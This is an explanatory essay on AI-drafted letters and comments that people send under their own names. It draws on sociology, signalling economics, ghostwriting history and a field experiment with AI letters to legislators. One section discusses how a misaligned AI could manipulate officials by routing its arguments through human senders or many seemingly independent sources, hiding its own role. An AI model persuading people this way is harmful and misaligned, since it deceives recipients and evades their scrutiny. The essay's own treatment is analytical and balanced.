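# AI-drafted messages sent by people under their own names

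## What a signature on an AI-drafted message vouches for

People now use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to write letters to officials, public comments, job applications and private messages, which they send under their own names. Researchers study this practice as "AI-mediated communication", which Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) defined in *AI-Mediated Communication* as communication between people in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". Their main examples were auto-correct and Gmail's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that a user picks with a tap. The term now also covers longer messages that language models fit to their context and adapt as a conversation goes on, as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes. Senders commonly do not mention the AI,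 and Hancock and colleagues wrote that the recipient presumably assumes the sender produced the message.

A resident might get an email about a water bill from a group she supports. She clicks a link, answers a few prompts, such as "Why does this issue matter to you?", and sends the letter that AI drafts from her answers. Her state legislator receives a fluent, personal letter with her name at the bottom. The example prompt comes from Quorum's *AI-Powered Personalization Is the New Standard in Grassroots Advocacy* (2025), which describes the company's own software for advocacy groups. According to Quorum, the AI turns a supporter's answer into a message that is "clear, emotionally resonant, and aligned with the campaign's goal". Campaign managers set the message's tone and length, and supporters can still write their own letters if they prefer.

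### Drafter, sender and sponsor

Three parties contributed to that letter. The language model that wrote it is the drafter. The group that arranged the campaign and supplied the tool is the sponsor. The resident who signed the letter and answers for it is the sender, and she is the only one of the three the legislator sees.

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman similarly divided the idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator produces the sound, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish, someone "committed to what the words say". We usually assume that one person fills all three roles, and Goffman found this so natural that he kept using "speaker" in that sense himself. But he noted routine exceptions, such as reading aloud from a prepared script.

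In the water-bill letter, the resident is the animator because she sends it, and the principal because it commits her. The author is harder to identify because Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the words. Gill (2023), in *Footing*, a short encyclopedia entry on Goffman's scheme, assigns the words to the author and the sentiments to the principal. This difference matters here because the sponsor selected the sentiment, the model selected the words, and the resident contributed a story and her consent. The separate terms "drafter" and "sponsor" distinguish the two jobs and allow for a letter with a drafter but no sponsor, such as one from a man who asks ChatGPT to help him contest a parking fine.

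### From corrected spelling to invented names

Hancock and colleagues proposed several dimensions for sorting AI-mediated messages, including magnitude, which is how much the AI changes, and autonomy, which is how far it works without the sender's supervision. As both rise, the sender goes from writing to revising to merely sending. Beyond that point, the important questions are who chose the conclusion and whether the person whose name appears agreed to anything.

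In the mildest case, a person writes a text and AI corrects it. The writer is still responsible for the opinion and for any faults in the text. Hancock and colleagues cite evidence that readers blame the sender, not the spellchecker, for spelling errors, and they think requiring a notice on every auto-corrected message would be absurd.

A person who revises an AI draft and sends it still holds the opinion and answers for it, but contributes more judgement than writing. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine of the teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, so they kept control of what the material was for. Participants also took a teacher's disclosure of AI use as information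 about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. The study is small and self-reported, but whether the sender reviewed the draft does seem the right thing to ask about.

Sometimes people send a draft without reading it. Such a sender may believe nothing in the letter beyond the opinion she typed into the prompt, but she must answer for all of it, including claims she has never seen. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which handles appeals over requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email after receiving AI-written submissions, some of them inaccurate or irrelevant, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). One official wrote that appeals can run so long that staff risk missing or misinterpreting the actual submission. Some of those appellants may have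 read every word before sending, but the office can't tell who read the draft carelessly and who didn't read it at all.

Recipients can also hold a sender less responsible for a message when they know that AI took part. Hancock and colleagues describe an early study in which people whose task-oriented conversations had gone badly assigned less responsibility to their partners if smart replies had been in use.

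When a sponsor provides the AI tool, the sponsor chooses the letter's opinion before anyone signs it. In CiviClick's *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy*, the advocacy-software company's chief executive explains that the client supplies a default message and the AI varies it, making it more conservative or more progressive, happy or angry, or even putting it in the dialect of South Boston. A person who approves the resulting letter holds its opinion in the sense that she does not object to it. A signature on a petition shows roughly the same thing, though a petition's recipient can see that many people signed one text. The letter's recipient can hold the signer to account, but in practice not the sponsor, whom the recipient may never identify. Even the sponsor may not know whose tool it is using. In *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs*, a sponsored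 interview in Campaigns & Elections, CiviClick's chief executive says the company removes its branding from the forms it supplies, so many of its agency customers' own clients do not know it is involved.

A tool can write the message and still let the sender choose the position. ModernAction, a site for writing to Congress, asks visitors policy questions, lets them skip any, and drafts a message using only the answers they give.

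In a falsely attributed message, someone uses a real person's name without consent. The message then reveals nothing about that person's opinion, and the person has nothing to answer for. Whoever submitted it does, and stays out of sight. A recipient may be unable to separate such messages from approved ones: when Southern California's air regulator queried a sample of people about comments sent in their names, five replied, of whom two confirmed sending a message and three knew nothing of it, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). (The chief executive of CiviClick, whose platform the campaign used, suggested that the three might have forgotten, and said that AI did not write those letters.)

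Last comes the invented name, where no sender exists to hold the opinion or to answer for it. Neither forgery nor invention requires AI.

### What the recipient infers

An aide who opens a signed letter normally draws five conclusions about the sender, mostly without noticing:

- the sender exists;
- the sender holds the view;
- the sender cares enough to have written;
- the sender had the experience that the letter describes;
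- the sender reasons as well as the letter does.

How many of these are safe depends on how the letter came about.

| How the message came about | Exists | Holds the view | Cares enough to write | Had the experience | Reasons this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI corrects the person's text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, polish aside |
| AI drafts, the person revises | Yes | Yes | Less certain | Yes, if the person checked | In part |
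| AI drafts, the person sends it unread | Yes | The gist only | Barely | Only if the person supplied it | No |
| A sponsor's tool drafts, the person approves | Yes | Assents to it | Barely | Only if the person supplied it | No |
| Someone uses a real name without consent | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Someone invents the name | No | No | No | No | No |

"No" here means that the message gives no grounds for the inference. The resident may be an excellent reasoner; her letter is just not evidence of it.

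AI drafting first weakens the inference that the signer did the reasoning in the message. The inference that the signer exists lasts longest and is the easiest for a recipient to check, by looking up the name and address. But a forged letter signed with a real person's name passes the same check.

A letter that took an evening to write shows more care than one that took two clicks, because it took more effort, though even two clicks is more than most people do. Some of the government-school teachers in the Punjab study would not use AI to mark quizzes, even when they had an answer key, because they expected students to look for evidence of the teacher's effort, not because they were worried about accuracy.

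Whether a reader can infer that the sender had the experience described in a message depends on where the story came from. Quorum's tool starts from the supporter's own answer, so a line about a contaminated well may be true. But a model asked for a moving letter and given no story can make one up, and a sender who does not read the draft will not catch it.

Someone who reads a draft and fully agrees with it believes it no less than someone who laboured over every sentence. Goffman doubted that even people speaking off the cuff always use their own words or take the position those words express. But officials who read letters also want to know how strongly people feel, why they feel that way, and whether they would have raised the matter unprompted. Approval of a ready-made text is poor evidence of any of these.

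A signature can matter to a recipient because it commits the sender to the content and because it makes the content evidence about the sender. The commitment holds for every message the sender knowingly sends, even one they haven't read. But the content becomes weaker evidence about the sender when another person or an AI drafts it.

### Ghostwriters before AI

Ghostwriting by humans raised the same problem long ago. Goffman remarked in passing that interpreters often translate speeches that somebody else wrote for the speaker, who still commits himself to them. Few listeners feel cheated when a politician uses a speechwriter, because they know speechwriters exist and mainly want the politician's commitment to what the speech says.

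Form letters worked differently because thousands of people signed one text written by a sponsor, and the repetition revealed the sponsor. CiviClick's chief executive reports hearing from lawmakers and their staff that they do not particularly want pre-written messages (CiviClick, 2024). Legisletter, which also sells drafting software, claims that agencies count 500 identical comments as one submission. Both companies profit from the belief that form letters fail, so their claims are weak evidence of how badly form letters fail. Still, a reader who receives the same paragraph from 200 people can tell that they did not each write it themselves.

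Medical ghostwriting had neither safeguard, since readers did not expect a hidden writer and no repeated text exposed one. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) gives the fullest account here. More than 14,000 plaintiffs had brought claims against the drug company Wyeth over breast cancers they developed while taking its menopausal hormone therapy, Prempro. Fugh-Berman, a paid expert witness in the litigation, drew on about 1,500 internal documents uncovered in the case.

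Wyeth hired a medical communications firm, DesignWrite, which wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth for comment. The academic who was to sign the article first received it as a second draft, which Wyeth had already approved. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped to submit to a journal. Wyeth paid the firm $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and $20,000, later $25,000, for each of 20 review articles. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing. In the documents, "writer" means the ghostwriter and "author" means the academic, which is nearly the reverse of Goffman's usage.

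Some, but not all, of the academics simply signed. One co-author complained of "many factual errors" in the outline and withheld her agreement until DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. But the companies generally allowed revisions only if the marketing messages survived, and planners moved academics' names from one paper to another. The sponsor's tool of today follows nearly the same process, with a language model in place of the human writers. The sponsor settles the conclusion in advance, a draft is written to fit it, and a respectable person is invited to approve it.

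Readers lost the evidence that a signature normally gives them. *Ghostwriting* (2009), by the editors of *PLoS Medicine*, says that readers expect the academics named on a paper to have done the work and then used their own expertise to write it up. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, another critique of the practice, calls academic authorship "an assertion of intellectual responsibility", and in that sense the signatures did make the academics responsible for the articles. But a doctor reading a review article believed that an independent expert had weighed the studies. Many of the ghostwritten articles disputed the link between hormone therapy and breast cancer, a risk that a large trial demonstrated in 2002.

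### Cost, variety and scale

AI makes drafting much less work. DesignWrite's fees don't show what an email to a legislator used to cost, because a review article is a very different product. But vendors advertise the saving even for short emails. OneClickPolitics' *New Feature* advises clients to prepare 10 to 15 versions of each email, all "driving the same message", and promises that ChatGPT will halve the time this takes.

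The variety of AI-drafted messages may matter more than the effort they save. Legisletter advertises regulatory comments that are each "structurally unique", with a different length, angle and set of cited provisions, and contrasts them with the templates that agencies lump together. Its selling point is that the recipient will not recognise the comments as form letters.

Scale is the least new of the three. Form letters already allowed it, and if CiviClick's chief executive is right about the Southern California campaign, a sponsor could send one agency more than 20,000 messages without AI writing any of them. But sponsors used to have to choose between ghostwritten texts, which looked independent but took time and money, and form letters, which could go out under any number of names but were easy to recognize. A language model lets a sponsor send thousands of letters that do not resemble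 one another, each under a real person's name. Like the doctor reading the review article, the official who opens one sees nothing on the page that points to anyone but the signer.

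## How an audience discounts a message, and what a hidden drafter changes

A listener who knows that a speaker wants something usually gives the speaker's words less weight. Nearly everyone discounts what salesmen and lobbyists say in this way. To discount a message by the right amount, the listener needs to know whose interests shaped it and how much effort it took to send. A hidden drafter obscures both. Two economics papers from long before language models explain why this matters.

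### Cheap talk and the speaker's interests

Cheap talk is communication that costs the speaker nothing and that the listener cannot verify. In the model of Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The two may want different actions. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither party could do better by changing strategy alone, and found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem stands.)

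In an example with invented numbers, a flood has done between 0 and 100 in damage to a resident's house, with every value equally likely. She knows the figure, but the official who awards repair grants does not. He wants the grant to equal the damage, while she wants it to be 10 higher. Each dislikes a grant above or below their own target.

If the official believed any figure the resident gave, she would add 10. Expecting this, he would subtract 10, so she would add 20, and so on until the figures meant nothing. But he can still believe two vague messages: "minor" for damage below 30 and "serious" for damage above it. He awards 15 for "minor" and 65 for "serious", the midpoints of the two ranges. A resident with damage of 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both grants. Residents with less damage prefer the smaller grant and those with more prefer the larger one, so they have no reason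 to lie.

If she wanted 2 more than the damage, her message could distinguish up to five ranges of damage, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If she wanted 25 more, he would award 50 whatever she wrote. His typical error (the root mean square) would be 29 points if he learned nothing, 18 if she wanted 10 more than the damage, and 8 if she wanted 2 more.

All of this assumes that the official knows how far apart their interests are. Now suppose he thinks he is hearing from a resident who wants 2 more than the damage, but a building contractor's tool drafted her letter, and the contractor wants 25 more. The damage is 45. Writing for herself, she would have placed it between 36 and 64 and received 50. The contractor would like 70, and the nearest grant on offer is the 82 that goes with the top range, so the letter puts the damage there. Had the contractor written under its own name, the official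 would have ignored the letter. With her signature on it, the same contractor gets a grant nearly twice the size of the damage. (She does have to be willing to sign, which matters a good deal below.)

### Effort as a signal

A letter is not quite cheap talk, because writing one takes time. A message's effort signal is what it shows about its sender because it took time or skill to write. The theory of such signals comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Education can separate good applicants from bad ones only if the total burden of getting it, in money, time and discomfort, is lower for the good ones. Otherwise, applicants facing the same wages all make the same choice about education, and the employer learns nothing from it.

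In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker stays out if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1.
- A more productive worker gets the education if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2.

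Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

People who might write to officials differ more in how much they hope to gain than in how much effort a letter takes. Only someone who worries about the water supply will give up an evening to write about it. The logic is the same, because the effort matters relative to what the sender hopes to gain.

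Spence also showed that if education costs the less productive workers *a*₁ per unit and the more productive ones *a*₂, the requirement must lie between 1/*a*₁ and 1/*a*₂ to sort applicants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI cuts these costs from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.15. The requirement must now lie between 5 and about 6.7. If an employer keeps asking for 1.5, everybody will meet the requirement. Raising it to just over 5 would sort applicants again, but the more productive ones would then have to spend about 0.75 to stand out, up from about 0.5. They would be worse off even though each unit costs them less than a third of what it did.

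Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar result in a fuller model, where the receiver sees the message but not whether the sender used AI. AI saves weaker senders more effort than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them. Senders can also offer what Vaccari calls a hard signal, such as a supervised work trial, for which AI is a poor substitute. The receiver may still learn everything if stronger senders produce more or give harder evidence, though the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves. Or both kinds of sender may submit the same thing, because standing out takes more effort than it is worth. In some cases, more checking leaves the receiver knowing less, because it leads the AI provider to serve the weaker senders instead of the stronger ones.

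This is a theoretical model with only two levels of ability and no data. It suggests that messages can still be informative when writing takes little effort, if recipients raise their standards or ask for something else. For a legislator, a harder signal to send might be a visit to the district office. But legislators don't set a minimum standard for letters, and most constituents don't know what it would take to stand out.

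Other models also give mixed results. In *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, AI generally improves communication when the difficulty is getting a point across, but may make high-quality messages harder to distinguish when the purpose of writing is to signal quality. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates the loss in one labour market by modelling how hiring would change if writing took no effort.

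### What one letter is worth

The size of the loss depends on how much AI raises the number of letters from people who care, compared with people who don't. In an invented example, a district has 10,000 constituents, and one in ten cares strongly about the water supply. Each person who cares strongly writes an individual letter with probability 0.20, and everyone else does so with probability 0.01.

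| | Strong carers who write | Others who write | All letters | Chance that a letter comes from a strong carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 290 | 0.69 |
| With AI | 300 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 1,200 | 0.25 |

Before AI, the probability that a person cares strongly is 0.10, and it rises to 0.69 if the legislator gets a letter from them. If AI raises the probability of writing to 0.30 for people who care strongly and 0.10 for people who don't, a letter raises the probability that its writer cares strongly only to 0.25. The legislator gains by hearing from 100 more people who care strongly, but also receives 900 letters from people who don't.

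A legislator who has not noticed the change still believes that a letter has a 0.69 chance of coming from a strong carer, so she attributes about 830 of the 1,200 letters to strong carers when the true figure is 300. The increase in letters should suggest to her that something has changed, but a surge of public concern would cause the same increase. If she uses the old writing rates to estimate how many strong carers would produce 1,200 letters, she gets about 5,800, or more than half the district, when the true number is still 1,000.

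Spence's employer would eventually correct this kind of mistake, because he sees how the people he hires turn out and revises his beliefs. The legislator rarely learns whether a letter-writer was deeply worried about the water supply or just clicked a link, so a belief she formed when letters took effort to write can last for years. Readers' assumptions do seem slow to change. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people who were told nothing about possible AI use judged a message as though the sender had written all of it.

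Once the legislator notices the change, she can lower her estimate to 0.25, which is correct on average, but she then applies the same estimate to the person who spent the evening writing. That person loses most of the reward for the effort unless the letter contains something the others lack.

AI could also make a letter stronger evidence of concern. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of writing, which was 20 to 1 before AI and 3 to 1 afterwards. Suppose instead that AI mostly helped strong carers who had struggled to write, perhaps because English was not their first language, and raised the probabilities to 0.80 for strong carers and 0.02 for everyone else. The ratio would then be 40 to 1, and the probability that a letter writer cared strongly would be 0.82. The actual effect depends on who uses the tools. A sponsor's campaign that asks for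 two clicks probably attracts lukewarm people faster than committed ones, since many of the committed were already writing.

### Why a thousand letters may count as ten

Letters also carry information about the world, such as whether the treatment plant is failing. If 1,000 people each judged this for themselves, their mistakes would tend to cancel out. But if one drafter supplied the reasoning, the letters would share its mistakes, and more letters would not remove them.

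Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two letters. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every letter is wrong in the same way. If each letter's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* letters has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent letters has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent letters that would be as informative:

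*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Letters received | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.01 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the letters resemble each other mildly (*r* = 0.1), 1,000 of them count as about 10 independent letters. However many more arrive, they can never count as more than 1/*r*, so the first hundred provide nearly all the information.

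These correlations are much older than AI. Neighbours read the same newspaper, and form letters have an *r* close to 1. But a reader who recognises form letters can treat them all as one argument. Varied wording hides the resemblance, because the facts and reasoning can stay the same while every sentence changes. A reader who takes *r* for 0 when it is 0.1 overestimates how much evidence 1,000 letters provide by a factor of a hundred. Even without a sponsor, a thousand people who separately ask the same model why their water is brown may get much the same explanation and pass it on in good faith.

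The formula does not apply to a count of supporters. If 1,000 people approved the letters sent in their names, the legislator has 1,000 approvals, no matter who drafted the letters. But she would be wrong to also count them as 1,000 separate judgements about the plant.

### The argument that human senders remove the discount

Researchers who worry about advanced AI sometimes consider a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Discounting might seem to offer some protection, since people would be wary of anything such a system told them. Human senders could take that protection away. The argument has four premises:

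1. Listeners discount a speaker whose interests they know to differ from their own.
2. This would limit how far a misaligned AI could persuade people.
3. If a person sends the AI's words under her own name, listeners apply the discount that suits her.
4. The AI's aims still shape the words.

If all four hold, a misaligned AI could persuade people more effectively through human senders than in its own name.

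Good experimental evidence supports the first premise, though the discount is smaller than theory might suggest. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Some participants first saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 with it, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

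So people who had reason to distrust the speaker still moved more than two-thirds as far as people who had none. In the flood example, an official who knew that the contractor's interests were far enough from his own would have ignored the report altogether. Real listeners evidently discount less, perhaps because an argument, unlike a bare report of damage, contains reasons they can weigh for themselves. The warned participants wrote more and argued back more. Discounting protects people from a hostile speaker, but here it left them further from the expert view, because ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and defend the consensus among economists.

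The second premise is weaker, because it needs listeners to know or suspect that the AI's interests differ from theirs. Knowing that AI wrote the message may not be enough. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the messages, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. The warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment named an opponent, whereas these labels named only a kind of author. If that difference explains the results, a note saying "AI wrote this letter" would not restore the discount, because the reader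 would also need to know whose aims the drafter served.

It also follows that if nobody suspects the AI, sending its messages through people removes no discount. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* expects this to be the normal case. It argues that politicians would trust a hypothetical AI adviser that outperformed people at every remote job, because it had so often been useful. In its example, an AI wants a politician to distrust a long-serving human adviser. She hears the accusation from the AI and from six other sources, including her chief of staff, a think-tank report and a flood of constituent emails, some of them real. The six seem to corroborate the AI's claim, but all of them trace back to it. If their errors are perfectly correlated with the AI's, all seven together provide only as much evidence as one source.

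Here the human senders make one source look like several, which is a different effect from escaping a discount. This works on a politician who trusts the AI, and even better on one who has learned to be careful and looks for a second opinion.

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that much would change, because politicians already rely on technical advisers who exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived it. The author replies that such advisers could not also influence many of the other people around the politician, and that she still did most of the thinking herself. The comparison with advisers is fair for an AI that speaks in its own name, but it helps less with signed letters. A minister can allow for a general's preference for tanks because she knows the general is talking, but constituents' letters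 don't show whether an AI drafted them.

The third premise looks solid. Listeners can adjust only for the interests they can see, and they usually assume the sender wrote the message. A constituent's name may even add weight that no adviser could supply, because she has a vote. The fourth premise requires the AI to have an aim of its own and some way to serve it in a letter about water bills. That is speculative for a misaligned AI, but if we replace the AI with a sponsor, the premise describes an ordinary advocacy campaign. Legislators are used to discounting trade associations, so the argument's most immediate use is to explain what a trade association gains by making its case under the names of a thousand residents, which doesn't require the AI to have any aims.

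### How far the replies go

Senders at least sometimes read what they sign, and they can refuse to sign it. The resident with flood damage of 45 might object to a letter that puts it above 64. This check is probably the best protection against false statements about the sender's own life, because she is the person most likely to spot them. It works less well for claims about the wider world, which she may know no more about than the recipient does, and hardly at all for omissions, because the draft contains nothing for her to correct. How much senders change their drafts has to be measured. Medical ghostwriting is a discouraging precedent, since the academics' revisions generally left the marketing messages in place.

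Selection also affects what the recipient sees. Suppose a drafter offers the same slanted letter to 10,000 people and nine in ten refuse it. Nearly everyone has filtered carefully, but the recipient still gets 1,000 slanted letters and never sees the refusals.

Even so, those 1,000 people have to exist and agree, which seriously constrains any drafter. Hardly anyone will sign a letter demanding something they would hate, so an AI or a sponsor must work with opinions that people already hold, or at least do not mind. In a large population, many positions have some support, so a drafter can pick the one it likes and make that support look larger, better informed or more intense than it is. It can also attach a sincere complaint about water bills to a particular remedy. A drafter willing to use people's names without asking them does not face the constraint at all.

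Recipients may notice a slant that many letters share, and a large office that keeps its mail has a decent chance of seeing a pattern that no reader of a single letter could. If recipients could measure the slant, they could subtract it, and the letters would recover much of their value, because the shared error is what makes 1,000 letters count as 10. But if 600 letters mention rising bills and none mentions old pipes, the pattern could come from one model or from what residents care about. To tell which, the office needs to know what people would have written without AI, and that gets harder to find out as more people use it.

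*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI-generated content for both sides of an argument cancels out, without claiming to know whether it does. Theory supports this idea only partly. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders and finds that the receiver should consult senders whose biases are small and opposite, though even then the receiver does not learn everything. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which adding senders leads each one to reveal less and can leave the receiver worse off.

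Lu's conditions are hard to meet in public campaigns, where biases are often large and one side may have far more money. Opposing sponsors may also use the same model. Suppose letters in favour of a scheme overstate its benefits by 20 and letters against understate them by 20, while the model that drafts both sets adds 5 to the benefits stated in every letter. Averaging the two sides removes the sponsors' bias but not the model's. The LessWrong post adds that a rival system would need both a motive and an opportunity to expose a misaligned AI, and neither is certain.

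The reply that does most damage to the argument is that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. If a letter shows from published figures that a new water tariff will cost small households more, the legislator can check the figures and the reasoning, and the drafter's motives hardly matter. A resident who couldn't have put the case so well has done her a service by sending it. The labelling experiment fits this view, since the same words persuaded people equally under an AI's name and a human expert's. (It would look the same if readers had paid no attention to the source and none to the quality of the reasoning either, so it is not proof that they weighed the merits.)

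But an official also wants to know what happened to the sender and how much she cares, and can't learn either from the words alone. Even a sound argument can mislead if the drafter picked the facts it rests on. A legislator with 1,000 letters and one afternoon to read them is unlikely to look for the facts left out, and discounting the message was a quicker substitute for that search.

The replies narrow the argument considerably but don't refute it. Human senders are a poor channel for obvious lies and for demands that nobody supports, but a much better one for a plausible position backed by true statements that someone else selected, which is what most professional persuasion consists of.

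### What accountability secures

The recipient can still hold the sender to what she signed. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication assumes either cheap talk or verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A signature moves a letter some way from cheap talk towards disclosure. If the resident writes that her bill rose by 18% in March, the official can ask to see the bill. If the figure is wrong, she would be embarrassed, and in a grant application she might be in legal trouble. She therefore has a reason to check the draft, and the official has some reason to believe the figure before seeing the bill.

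The protection covers only claims in the letter that someone could check. The letter may give the 18% accurately but omit that the increase pays for replacing lead pipes. In principle the official could assume the worst about anything a letter leaves out, but this works only if he knows that the sender had the missing fact. Here the drafter left out the pipes and the resident may never have heard about them, so the official has nobody to blame for the omission.

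Responsibility for emphasis is just as hard to assign. A letter can be accurate throughout and still have four paragraphs on bills and only half a line on water quality. If the resident worries more about the water, the letter misrepresents her, but she approved it and may not have noticed.

Reputation discourages misleading messages among people who write to each other often. A colleague who keeps sending slick, misleading memos soon finds that nobody reads them, whoever drafts them. But most constituents write to a legislator only once or twice in their lives, too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Spence was interested in this kind of sender, and argued that the effort or expense of sending a signal can substitute for reputation. AI reduces that effort without giving the resident any more of a reputation. The sponsor runs repeated campaigns, and could get a bad reputation if recipients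 knew which letters were its own.

Senders can't be held accountable for insincerity. Nobody can show that the resident cares less about the water supply than she claims in her letter, and she would face no penalty even if they could.

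## The field experiment on letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, emailed almost every state legislator in the United States to test whether officials could recognise AI-drafted letters from the text alone. If so, officials could discount such letters without knowing who had arranged them. Kreps and Kriner published the results in the journal *New Media & Society* in 2023 and summarised them in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

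### How the experiment worked

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each. According to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, the researchers gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, 12 of these letters as examples, one for each side of each issue, and had it write 100 letters for each side of each issue. The requests were simple, such as "write a right-wing letter on gun control".

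The researchers created names for the senders by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau, the New York news site Gothamist reports. They had also phoned about 30 legislators' offices to ask how much email arrived each week, so that they could send theirs at a pace that spam filters would not flag. A program then sent student and AI letters in roughly equal numbers, one every other day. It sent 32,398 emails in all, about five to each of more than 7,100 legislators.

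Some press accounts got details of the experiment wrong. A West Virginia columnist wrote in The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023) that AI had generated all the letters and that students had copied some out by hand. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* printed the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3, with Kreps and Kriner's labels reversed. This was presumably a mistake, but readers could not have noticed it from the two paragraphs alone.

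### The reply rates

Legislators replied to 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. If each kind made up half of the emails, that is about 2,800 replies to student letters and 2,500 to AI letters. According to Blackwood, the researchers described the difference as statistically significant but small. A rough calculation that treats every email as independent puts the true gap between 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

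The AI letters got fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about 4 percentage points. On gun control and health care, the reply rates were virtually identical. On education the AI letters got more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the emails were split equally among the six issues, each comparison rests on about 2,700 letters of each kind, and chance could move the gap by 2 points either way. The results on gun control and health care are therefore only just compatible with a real gap as large as the overall one.

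We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how often legislators recognised the AI letters. If they ignored every AI letter they recognised, and the AI letters were otherwise as good as the students', then they recognised about one in nine of the GPT-3 letters they would otherwise have answered. But GPT-3's letters were probably also duller, since Kreps and Kriner describe even the best models as sometimes bland and repetitive, so dullness probably explains some of the lost replies.

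### Invented senders and real ones

The most important limit of the experiment is that none of the senders existed. The students wrote their letters on request, did not live in most of the districts, and may not have held the views they expressed. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of fake letter. It tests whether the text reveals that an AI wrote it, not what happens when a real resident signs an AI draft.

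None of the replies in the experiment went to a real constituent. When a real resident sends an AI-drafted letter, the legislator who answers it is writing to a voter who agreed to send it. The reply rate doesn't measure whether legislators misjudge how much such voters care.

According to The New Republic, the legislators all received an explanation of the study afterwards, and several wrote back about letters they had doubted. Some had disregarded emails whose writers didn't identify themselves as local. Others represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to raise doubts. One legislator from a less affluent district said his constituents "write like they talk", so he had taken the more formal AI letters for spam or for mail from elsewhere. One email mismatched the writer's name and gender, opening with "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a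 daughter."

Kreps found these answers heartening, but they came from people who had just learned that some of their mail was fake, which makes it easy to remember having had doubts. The reply rates suggest that few legislators acted on such doubts about the AI letters in particular.

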